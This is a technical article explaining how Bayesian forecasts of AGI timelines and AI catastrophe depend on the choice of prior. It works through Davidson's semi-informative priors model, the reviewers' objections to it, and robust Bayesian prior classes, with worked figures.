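# How far Bayesian forecasts of AI timelines and catastrophe depend on the prior

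## What a Bayesian forecast takes from its prior

Bayesian forecasting expresses uncertainty about the future as a probability and revises that probability by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Forecasters use it, formally or loosely, to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reach milestones such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. AGI means roughly software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Forecasts of when AI will reach such milestones are called AI timelines.

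Every Bayesian forecast starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity before the forecaster uses the evidence in question. Two careful people can reach different forecasts from the same facts because they started from different priors. In most of statistics, this matters less as data come in, but AI forecasting has little data of the kind that would bring the two forecasts together. If most of a forecast comes from its prior, better measurements of current systems will not settle their disagreement.

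### A small example

Suppose a company is about to try a new AI agent on a type of software job. Experience with similar products suggests that the agent is either strong, and finishes 80% of such jobs, or weak, and finishes 40%. Before the trial, a neutral forecaster gives each possibility a probability of 50%, and these probabilities are the forecaster's prior.

The company runs four jobs and the agent finishes three. The likelihood is the probability of this result as a function of the unknown quantity, here the agent's strength. A strong agent finishes exactly three of four jobs with probability 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.41, and a weak one with probability 4 × 0.4³ × 0.6 = 0.15, a ratio of 8 to 3.

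Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to one. This gives the posterior, the distribution after the update, which puts the probability that the agent is strong at 8/11, or 73%, and the probability that it is weak at 27%. The company cares about whether the agent will finish the next job. The predictive probability that it will is the average of the strong and weak agents' success rates, weighted by the posterior, which is 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.4 = 0.69.

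A sceptic who has seen many products disappoint starts with only a 10% probability that the agent is strong. The likelihood is the same, so the sceptic's odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 27. The posterior probability of a strong agent is then 23%, and the predictive probability for the next job is 49%. Both forecasters updated correctly on all the data.

In philosophy, the question of which prior is right is called the problem of the priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that the two core Bayesian rules, which require probabilities to be consistent and to be updated by rescaling, leave this question open. Subjective Bayesians allow any consistent prior. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free from bias, which usually means spreading probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. The choice of prior can affect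 even the direction of an update. After observing a hundred ravens, all black, some consistent priors make it more likely that the next raven will be black, while others make it less likely.

### Why priors usually fade

The table continues the example on the assumption that the agent keeps finishing three jobs out of four.

| Jobs run (finished) | Neutral: agent is strong | Neutral: next job succeeds | Sceptic: agent is strong | Sceptic: next job succeeds |
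|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 10% | 44% |
| 4 (3) | 73% | 69% | 23% | 49% |
| 12 (9) | 95% | 78% | 68% | 67% |
| 40 (30) | over 99.9% | 80% | over 99.9% | 80% |

Bayes' theorem in terms of odds shows what is going on:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior enters this product once, while each further batch of four jobs multiplies the odds by 8/3. After ten batches, the evidence has multiplied them by about 18,000. The neutral forecaster's odds are still nine times the sceptic's, but the difference between 18,000 to 1 and 2,000 to 1 barely affects a forecast for the next job.

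For models with a fixed number of parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives a general version of this result. With enough independent data, and under some technical conditions, the posterior approaches a narrow bell curve around the best-fitting value whatever the prior was, provided that the prior gave some probability to values near the true one. Updating multiplies the prior probability, so a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data. *Essays on Learning and Induction* says that two people whose priors assign zero to the same events can both be certain that shared information will eventually bring them into agreement.

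Forecasts can take a long time to converge. In the table, the gap between the two forecasts for the next job widens from 16 percentage points to 20 before it closes. *Merging Rate of Opinions via Optimal Transport on Random Measures* (2023) finds the same pattern in a far more general class of models. The distance between two Bayesians eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, but it can grow first, depending on how much confidence each of them places in the initial guess. Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that a finite amount of shared evidence can push two ideally rational people apart, and that even unlimited shared evidence does not guarantee that they avoid this.

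Forecasters can also agree and still be wrong. Both forecasters end up at 80%, although the agent finished 75% of its jobs, because both allowed only two possible rates and 75% was not one of them. Changing the prior over those two rates would never reveal the problem.

### When they do not fade

The record of an event that has never happened does little to distinguish between small probabilities. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance of occurring each year, and fifty years have passed without it. If that chance were one in ten, the probability of fifty years without the event would be only 0.5%, so a forecaster can all but rule that rate out. At one in a thousand the probability is 95%, and at one in ten thousand it is 99.5%. A forecaster who began by thinking these last two rates equally likely would now give 49% to the higher rate and 51% to the lower. Yet the two rates imply chances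 of 1% and 0.1% for the next decade, a tenfold difference that the fifty years have barely helped to resolve. It would take about 2,600 years without the event to favour the lower rate by ten to one.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it will stay unbuilt for long. Davidson also concludes that the forecast depends most on how easy one initially thought it would be to build AGI.

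Even with plentiful data, a forecast can depend heavily on its prior if the data measure the wrong quantity. Suppose the company wants to use its agent on projects that take months, and that the success rate on those projects equals the rate on short jobs multiplied by a carry-over factor. A thousand short jobs show that the short-job rate is 80%. One forecaster expects a carry-over factor of 0.5 and another expects 0.1, and neither thinks the short-job rate is evidence about the factor. They therefore predict success rates of 40% and 8% on the long projects, and the thousand jobs give neither of them a reason to revise the factor. Statisticians call the likelihood noninformative in this case. Timeline forecasts often contain a factor like this because the measurements come from benchmarks and the milestone concerns real work.

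Some forecasts include no likelihoods. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% has usually not said how probable today's observations would be if a catastrophe were coming and how probable if it were not. Without those probabilities, nobody can use Bayes' theorem to update a prior. The forecaster may have weighed the evidence carefully, but they did it in their head, so nobody else can separate the 10% into a prior and an update.

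### Three ways a prior enters an AI forecast

Davidson's report gives an example of a prior *updated on data*. It starts with a distribution over how much effort AGI will take, conditions on nobody having built it by the end of 2020, and calculates the probability that it will be built in later years. The report states both the prior and the likelihood, so a reader who dislikes the prior can substitute another and recalculate the forecast.

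Recent work more commonly uses a prior *pushed through a simulation*. The modeller writes down equations for AI progress, chooses a distribution for each input, then repeatedly draws values at random and runs the equations forward. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) works like this. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the note's author, Thomas Kwa, forecasts when AI will do nearly all the work of AI research and development. The model has eight parameters, and Kwa describes the assumptions behind them as "basically educated guesses" taken from other models and from asking around. Observations do inform the guesses, for example about the share of research tasks that AI had already automated by January 2026. But the method never compares the model's output with data to give less weight to parameter values that fit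 badly, so the spread of the results depends only on the spread of the inputs and the equations. Kwa would have liked to test the model on the years before 2026, but thinks this is probably not feasible because there was so little automation before 2025.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a larger simulation from which Kwa's is derived, shows how much a forecast can depend on such inputs. It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because the group now expected a smaller speed-up of AI research before that point.

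The third form is *a single probability for a yes-or-no claim*, such as "AI will cause a catastrophe this century". The prior is then also a single number, and it can strongly affect the answer. Suppose two people agree that some evidence is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. By the odds formula, that evidence moves one person from 1% to 2% and the other from 30% to 46%, so they end up 44 percentage points apart.

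### How far current forecasts differ

In an interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a much later date. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, said 2047.

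Such gaps may come from priors, evidence or definitions, and here the definitions clearly differ. Legg's minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. The panel's AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That definition is much more demanding, but the difference probably does not explain the whole gap. The Decoder reports that in the same interview Legg expected "full AGI", which could even develop new scientific theories, three to six years after the minimal kind. That would put it in the early 2030s, whereas the panel's experts gave their AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century.

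Evidence may explain some of the rest, since the facts change quickly and did so even while the panel was answering, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a given success rate. When the survey began, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

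People who share a prior and an observation can also reach different estimates because they disagree about how the observation came about. In an exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), Ann and Bob start with the same prior and see the same signal, but only Bob believes the signal is inflated by a fixed amount, so their estimates differ. Anyone who thinks benchmarks overstate the abilities of AI systems is in Bob's position, and would still disagree with the others after adopting their prior. Neither Legg nor the panel's median expert has published a prior separately from the evidence, so the remaining gap between them could come from different priors or from different views of how the evidence came about.

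### Robust Bayesian analysis

Robust Bayesian analysis measures how much an answer changes when the analyst replaces the prior or, in wider versions, the likelihood with reasonable alternatives. If the answer barely changes, the analyst need not defend the prior further, but when it changes a lot, reporting the range of answers is more honest than reporting any single number from it.

Watson and Holmes (2015) point out in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* that the founders of modern Bayesian statistics did not think beliefs were precise enough for the strict view, on which a Bayesian states a belief, updates it and acts on it without further investigation. Bruno de Finetti wrote that "any opinion (so much more the initial one) is only vaguely acceptable", and wanted to know how the answer changes when the initial opinion shifts within a reasonable neighbourhood. Leonard Savage made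 a similar concession in 1954, and the idea of checking departures from a working prior goes back to 1952 papers by Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good.

Robust Bayesian analysis, which studies how much a posterior depends on the prior, became a research programme in the 1980s, with James Berger as a central figure. His premise, in a 1984 paper, was that nobody can state a prior without error, especially in limited time. A posterior computed from one exact prior is therefore more precise than the beliefs behind it. Researchers in this period either measured the effect of a slight change to the prior or calculated the lowest and highest answers that a class of priors could give. Berger surveyed the field in 1994, near the end of its busiest years.

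Interest declined after that and stayed low through the 2000s. Watson and Holmes attribute this mainly to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that draws samples from a posterior too complicated to calculate directly, and to the flexible models, including hierarchical ones, that developed alongside it. Because these models could take almost any shape, the risk of choosing one that was too narrow seemed less pressing. Watson and Holmes thought the subject deserved another look, partly because very large datasets had led statisticians back to approximations known to be wrong.

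Software revived prior sensitivity analysis. In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023) note that empirical studies seldom report how sensitive their results are to the prior, and suggest that the available methods were too awkward for everyday use. By one estimate, over a hundred thousand people were then using programs such as Stan and PyMC, often with the software's default priors. Kallioinen and colleagues' package, priorsense, takes a fitted model and estimates how the posterior would change under a slightly stronger or weaker prior, usually without refitting the model. They caution against adjusting a prior until the warnings stop, because the check is meant to find priors that nobody chose deliberately.

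A tool of this kind needs a posterior, so it can't be used on a simulation with no update or on a bare probability of catastrophe. The only way to check those is the older, more laborious method of changing the inputs and seeing how the result changes.

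## Forecasting AGI from the years without it

In his 2021 report, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people treat as the start of AI research. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing else about the field. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. His definition of AGI also requires that the software cost no more than a human doing the same work.

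The forecast then depends on little except a prior and a count of failures, so the contribution of each is easy to see.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the n days so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, p, and used a uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over all values of p between 0 and 1. After n sunrises, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) for the next one. This is the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

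For AGI, each year from 1957 to 2020 is a trial, and all 64 trials failed. Adding the two imaginary trials gives one success in 66, so the probability of AGI in 2021 is 1/66. The probability that AGI does not arrive in 2021 is 65/66, the probability that it then does not arrive in 2022 is 66/67, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities for the sixteen years from 2021 through 2036 gives 65/81, or about 80%, because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 20%.

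The rule looks much worse when applied from 1956, when the record held only the two imaginary trials. It gave a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance (10/11) within ten years. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for expressing ignorance, also starts at 50% and gives 82% for the first ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is the record of failures, but a sensible forecaster would have had doubts before the record began. Davidson argues that a forecast that starts out far too optimistic is still too optimistic after 64 failures, so the 20% is also too high.

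The rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance of success in the first ten years is 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials, and 99% with one-month trials.

### A prior that starts lower

Davidson keeps the repeated trials and makes the prior adjustable. His model has four inputs:

- the first-trial probability, which is the chance that the first unit of effort produces AGI;
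- the number of virtual successes, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds to that initial estimate as failures come in;
- the start date, before which failures don't count;
- the definition of a trial, which can be a year or some amount of research or computation.

The prior over p is a beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters that work like counts of earlier successes and failures. Laplace's uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). A prior with one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N is Beta(1, N − 1), so it has N − 1 virtual failures. Its density is (N − 1)(1 − p)ᴺ⁻².

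The likelihood of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood only raises the exponent, so the posterior is Beta(1, N − 1 + n), with the real failures added to the imaginary ones. Write k for their total, N − 1 + n. The probability that the next m trials all fail is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ over the posterior:

∫₀¹ k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵐ dp = k/(k + m)

The probability of at least one success is whatever remains:

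**P(AGI within the next m trials) = m / (N − 1 + n + m)**

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. With n = 64 and m = 16, the formula then gives 16/81, the same 20% as before. For first-trial probabilities of 1/100, 1/300 and 1/1000, it gives 16/179, 16/379 and 16/1079, or 8.9%, 4.2% and 1.5%. These match the figures in Davidson's report.

The formula also shows how long a wait for AGI a first-trial probability implies. Starting from 1956, with n = 0, the chance of success reaches 50% after N − 1 trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore implies a median wait of 299 years and a 25% chance of AGI within the first century.

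The choice of unit doesn't matter if the forecaster first sets the chance of success over some period and then derives N from it. Suppose they assign a 10% chance to AGI in the first twenty years. N − 1 is then 180 with yearly trials and 2,160 with monthly trials. The numbers of past failures and future trials are also twelve times as large with monthly trials, so the fraction stays the same.

### Why the first-trial probability dominates

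In this formula the prior is equivalent to N − 1 imaginary failures. A prior of 1/300 adds 299 of them to the 64 real ones, and a prior of 1/1000 adds 999. The real failures outnumber the imaginary ones only in Laplace's case, where there is a single imaginary failure.

The 64 years without AGI contribute little to the forecast. If they are left out (n = 0), the chance of success within 16 years is 13.9% for a first-trial probability of 1/100, 5.1% for 1/300 and 1.6% for 1/1000. Including them lowers these to 8.9%, 4.2% and 1.5%. The evidence cuts the highest forecast by about a third but barely changes the lowest, because a first-trial probability of 1/1000 already makes 64 years without AGI likely.

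Davidson also varied the other inputs. The table shows some of his results for the probability of AGI by 2036. The first row uses a start date of 1956 and one virtual success, and each later row changes one of these.

| Setting | First-trial probability 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in 1956, one virtual success | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Start in 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| Start in 1945 | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
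| Start in 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 virtual successes | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.93% |
| 0.5 virtual successes | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 2 virtual successes | 11% | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| 10 virtual successes | 14% | 5.1% | 1.6% |

The forecast changes sixfold across the first row. It changes very little down the right-hand column, because the start date and virtual successes only affect how strongly the forecaster updates on failure, and a sceptic hardly updates anyway. More extreme first-trial probabilities widen the range further, with 1/50 giving a forecast of 12% and 1/3000 giving 0.52%.

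Davidson gives a reason for each start date. By his reckoning, 2000 is roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, 1945 is the date of the first digital computer, and around 1650 philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. He also tried 5000 BC, because people have always wanted to automate their work. That start date gives about 0.2% whatever the first-trial probability, but only if a year in the ancient world counts as much as a year of modern research. When he weighted each year by its technological progress, the years before 1956 counted as 139 trials, and the forecast with a first-trial probability of 1/300 came to 3.1%.

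The number of virtual successes, v, determines how strongly failures lower the forecast. If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N, the chance on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). For a forecaster who starts at 1/100 and sees fifty years of failure, the estimate for the next year falls to 1/105 with ten virtual successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/600 with 0.1. Davidson finds the fall to 1/600 much too large a reaction to a fairly unsurprising run of failures, and he prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1.

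The effect of the number of virtual successes depends partly on what the forecaster holds fixed. At a first-trial probability of 1/100, going from 1 to 0.5 virtual successes cuts the forecast for 2036 from 8.9% to 6.4%, but it also cuts the chance of AGI in the first hundred years from 50% to 43%. A forecaster who wanted to keep that chance near 50% would have to raise the first-trial probability to about 1/50, and the forecast for 2036 would then be 8.0%. The number of virtual successes also matters more over longer periods. At 1/100, the same halving cuts the probability of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

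### Where 1/300 comes from

The first-trial probability needs support from outside the model because the forecast depends heavily on it. Davidson looked for this support in four reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

He gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. After allowing for the failures this list leaves out, he arrives at a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. He thinks anything below 1/3000 is hard to defend, because it would give a well-funded field less than about a 3% chance of reaching a central aim in a century.

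He gets an upper limit of 1/130 from technologies that have transformed work and society, assuming that history contains two such transformations and that their probability in any year rises with the amount of technological progress that year. He also applies the same reasoning to other transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020. If the first-trial probability were much above 1/100, implausibly many of them would arrive within a decade. The best data are on notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in each further year of work, but he considers this class the least informative because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI.

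From these, Davidson settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central value of "~1/300, perhaps higher". He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. The research group Epoch AI similarly notes in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) that the choice of reference classes makes a very large difference to the model's conclusions.

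Any prior of this kind should describe what was reasonable to believe in 1956, but the person choosing it in 2021 knows that the next 64 years passed without AGI. If that knowledge led them to choose a lower prior, the calculation counts the same failures twice and the forecast is too low. It is hard to check whether this happened.

### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort when the field is growing quickly. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years of work on AI. He uses percentages because his uncertainty about the effort required spans several orders of magnitude. Percentages also fit a standard economic model of research, in which each 1% increase in cumulative effort improves technology by a constant percentage, unless past progress makes later research too much easier.

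He sets the new first-trial probability by asking how fast he had implicitly expected the field to grow. His answer is 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. A field growing at that rate gets the same forecast as before. AI was growing faster, at about 11% a year judging by its peer-reviewed papers, so each calendar year contained roughly as many trials as two and a half typical years. That makes about 160 past failures and 40 trials still to come by 2036, and the formula gives 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%. The forecast rises because the extra future trials outweigh the extra past failures.

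Another version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. This requires a way to convert research into an equivalent amount of computation, which Davidson based on an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 44, equal to about five and a half doublings of computing power, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. If one doubling of research is equivalent to five doublings of computation, the forecast is 7% if the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. He averaged these with higher estimates based on the computation in human brains and in evolution to get 15%.

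| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The definition of a trial makes almost no difference in the low column, which combines a first-trial probability of 1/1000 with cautious assumptions about growth. In the other columns, the definition can matter as much as the first-trial probability. A late start has a larger effect here than it did with calendar years, because the fast-growing inputs imply many more failed trials before 2020 that a late start can remove.

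Davidson's overall estimate of about 8% is a weighted average of these versions, with some probability assigned to AGI being impossible. Other inputs he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%. The low end combines 1/1000 with no weight on computation, while the high end combines 1/100 with fast growth and mostly late start dates. He considers both quite extreme, since each combines several inputs that push the estimate in the same direction.

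### What the reviewers objected to

Four academics reviewed a draft whose central estimate was about 7%. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser thought 7.3% was far too precise for such a vague question and such subjective inputs. They favoured a wider range, or no precise probability.

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, also disliked using a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50% for heads, so the percentage alone doesn't distinguish them. The beta prior contains some of this information, since the virtual successes reflect how confident the forecaster is, but the information is lost in the final percentage. He also worried about events that would change the chance of success from year to year, such as a government turning against AI research or one country attacking another to stop it getting AGI first. Still, he called the report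 the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, and thought its central estimate was as reasonable as any other single number.

In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson objected mainly to the shape of the distribution. If the true distribution peaks somewhere in the future and the model's curve falls from the first year onwards, the two may still have similar medians, but they will differ most in their early parts. The forecast for 2036 comes from that early part. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the prior puts 17.6% of its probability before the end of 2020 and 21.1% before the end of 2036, so the whole forecast depends on the 3.5 percentage points in between.

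This is the most serious objection, because a constant chance of success is plainly unrealistic. Researchers build on earlier work, and AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 2020. Davidson offers three defenses of using Bernoulli trials, which are trials that each have the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others.

One reply is to start counting later, once success is a real possibility. This helps, but a sudden jump from no chance to a constant chance is also unrealistic.

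His better reply is to build the stages into the model. He supposed that AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty, and kept the chance of completing them all in the first hundred years at 25%. Success in the early decades became much less likely, as it should. But the forecast for 2036 rose, from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because keeping the hundred-year total fixed moved probability from the early decades to later ones. When he required ten steps in sequence, after about fifty years the yearly chance of success was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

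He also argues that readers need not believe AI development literally consists of trials, because the trials serve to generate a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and readers can judge that distribution directly. He expects that using another reasonable distribution with the same initial view of the difficulty, the same reaction to failure and the same growth in effort would change the answer by less than a factor of two. He admits that this argument is inconclusive.

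The defence works only while the forecaster knows nothing about how many steps remain. In Davidson's example, Laplace's rule gives a problem that is still unsolved after 64 years of work a 20% chance of being solved by 2036. If AGI requires solving three such problems, and they are independent, the chance that all three are solved by then is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Knowing that most of the steps were already complete could instead raise the probability, but the model cannot take either kind of knowledge into account.

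### The same calculation at the start of 2027

The 8% estimate and the 1% to 18% range date from 2021. Davidson calculated that ruling out AGI by 2025 would lower the central estimate from 8.0% to 4.6%.

In the calendar-year version, if 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures, with ten trials left through the end of 2036. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then gives a chance of AGI by that date of 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%, down from 4.2%. For 1/100 the result is 5.6%, and for 1/1000 it is 0.9%.

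Almost all of the fall comes from having fewer years left. The chance of success in the next year has fallen only slightly, from 1/364 to 1/370. In this model, every year without AGI lowers the chance for the following year, whatever AI systems learned to do in the meantime. The calculation would give the same 2.6% if they had not improved at all since 1956.

Davidson meant the 2.6% as a starting point to which people could add evidence, so he deliberately excluded the achievements of AI research, expert opinion and estimates of how much work remains. Anyone who has followed the field would need to adjust the figure for such evidence before using it as a forecast. In 2021 he thought that the distance between existing systems and AGI should lower the probability for the next few years, and that expert surveys might raise it for later decades.

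The starting point would still matter after adding the evidence. His report gives no likelihood for that evidence, but suppose, as an illustration, that everything known about current AI systems is twenty times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. By the odds formula, the forecaster who began at 1/300 would move from 2.6% to 35%. The one who began at 1/100 would reach 54%, and the one who began at 1/1000 would reach 16%.

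## Sets of priors and the range of answers they give

Changing the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 moves Davidson's 2021 forecast of AGI by 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%. In all the priors compared, the density is highest where p, the yearly chance of AGI, is zero, and it falls steadily as p rises. Someone could reasonably prefer a prior with another shape, such as one that peaks above zero or one that assigns some probability to AGI being impossible.

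To cover such cases, a robust analysis takes a class of priors that the analyst considers reasonable and recomputes the forecast across the whole class. The range from the lowest to the highest result measures the forecast's global sensitivity. The hard part is choosing the class. Watson and Holmes note that it has to capture plausible doubts about the original prior while staying easy to specify and compute with. A class that is too small leaves out priors that sensible people hold, while one that is too large includes absurd priors, which make a wide range of answers much less informative.

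### Four classes

A *parametric family* contains priors of one mathematical form, with parameters that vary between limits. An example is Davidson's set of priors with one virtual success and a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100. This class is easy to elicit, because an expert only has to give a range for a quantity with a clear meaning. It includes unreasonable priors only if the limits are too wide (a first-trial probability of 1/2 gives Laplace's rule), but it excludes priors of any other form.

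An *epsilon-contamination class* keeps most of an original prior, P₀, and replaces a fraction ε of it with some other prior, Q:

(1 − ε)P₀ + εQ

Berger and Berliner (1986) gave this class an early and detailed treatment in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*. The expert has to say how much of the prior probability might be misplaced. If Q can be any distribution, the class includes priors that put a lump of probability on one exact rate for no reason. Analysts therefore often restrict Q, and *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* mentions requiring it to be symmetric or single-peaked.

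A *density ratio class* sets a floor and a ceiling for the density. It contains every curve that fits between them, rescaled to a total probability of one. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (Wang, Evans and Nott, 2025) describes a way to elicit the bounds. The expert gives a range for each of several quantiles (values with a stated share of the probability below them). The analyst then picks shapes for the floor and ceiling and finds the tightest pair consistent with those ranges. The ceiling rules out lumps of probability at single values, but the class still includes jagged curves that jump between the two bounds.

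The last class contains all priors with certain *fixed quantiles*. The expert sets these by answering simple questions, such as what yearly chance of AGI the true chance is equally likely to be above or below. But the answers don't restrict how the probability is spread between the quantiles. If the expert fixes only the median, the class includes a prior that gives a 50% probability to AGI being impossible and 50% to AGI being certain to arrive in the first year. The 64 years without AGI rule out the second possibility, so this prior's forecast drops to zero.

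The table applies these classes to the 2021 forecast, with 64 failed trials and 16 to come by the end of 2036. The original prior, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, gives a forecast of 4.2%.

| Class | What the forecaster accepts | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric family | First-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 | 1.5% | 8.9% |
| Epsilon-contamination | 90% of the original prior, any Q | 3.7% | 5.1% |
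| Epsilon-contamination | 50% of the original prior, any Q | 1.9% | 10% |
| Density ratio | Ceiling at 2 times the floor | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| Density ratio | Ceiling at 10 times the floor | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Fixed quantiles | The original quartiles | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Fixed quantiles | The original median only | 0% | 9.4% |

### Finding the worst Q

The epsilon-contamination class contains infinitely many priors, but two of them determine the range of forecasts. The probability of the 64 failures is L(p) = (1 − p)⁶⁴, and the probability of at least one success in the next sixteen trials is h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. Under any prior, the forecast is the average of h × L divided by the average of L. For the original prior, the average of L is 299/363, or 0.824, and the average of h × L is 299/363 − 299/379, or 0.0348, so the forecast is 4.2%.

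Mixing in Q changes both averages, so the forecast becomes

F = [(1 − ε) × 0.0348 + ε × E(hL)] / [(1 − ε) × 0.824 + ε × E(L)]

where E stands for an average over Q. Now ask whether some Q can push F above a given level c. Multiplying by the denominator and collecting terms turns F > c into

(1 − ε)(0.0348 − 0.824c) + ε × E[(h − c)L] > 0

Q appears only in the last term, as an average of (h − c)L over p. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so if any Q gets the forecast above c, so does the Q that puts all its probability on the p where (h − c)L is largest. The highest forecast therefore comes from a point mass. By the same argument with the inequality reversed, so does the lowest.

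The forecast is lowest when all of the weight ε is on p = 0, where AGI is impossible and the 64 failures were certain. With ε = 0.1, the forecast is then 0.9 × 0.0348 / (0.9 × 0.824 + 0.1), or 3.7%.

A larger p makes AGI by 2036 more likely but the record of failures less likely, so the highest forecast comes from an intermediate p. Setting the derivative of (h − c)L to zero gives (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.8(1 − c). Solving this together with the equation for F gives a p of about 1.7% a year and a forecast of 5.1%. At that rate, the chance of AGI within sixteen years is 24%, but the 64 failures had a probability of only 33%, compared with 82% under the original prior. Updating on the failures therefore cuts Q's share from 10% to 4.3%, and the forecast is 0.957 × 4.2% + 0.043 × 24% = 5.1%.

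Restricting Q narrows the range a little. If Q's density can never rise as the rate increases, the highest forecast drops to 4.8%, which comes from spreading Q's probability evenly between zero and about 3.2% a year. In the fixed-quantile class, the point-mass argument applies separately to each interval between quantiles, so the priors that give the highest and lowest forecasts put each quarter of the probability on a single rate.

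How sensitive the answer is also depends on the question. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures and the Relationship to Prior-Data Conflict*, use a 1973 result by the statistician Peter Huber for the posterior probability of a statement about the parameter itself. If the original posterior probability is P, the highest value in the class is

(P + ε*r) / (1 + ε*r), with ε* = ε/(1 − ε)

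Here r is the largest ratio of posterior to prior density among the parameter values that make the statement true. For example, the statement that the yearly chance of AGI exceeds 1% has a posterior probability of 2.6% under the original prior, and with ε = 0.1 this can range from 2.3% to 9.1%. The highest value is about four times the lowest, although the forecast for 2036 changes by less than half.

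### Why any shape can matter less than a change in N

The contamination class gives a narrower range (3.7% to 5.1%) than the family that varies only the first-trial probability (1.5% to 8.9%), even though it places no restriction on Q. This is because contamination leaves 90% of the original prior in place, while changing the first-trial probability replaces the entire curve. Going from 1/300 to 1/100 moves 39% of the prior probability to higher rates.

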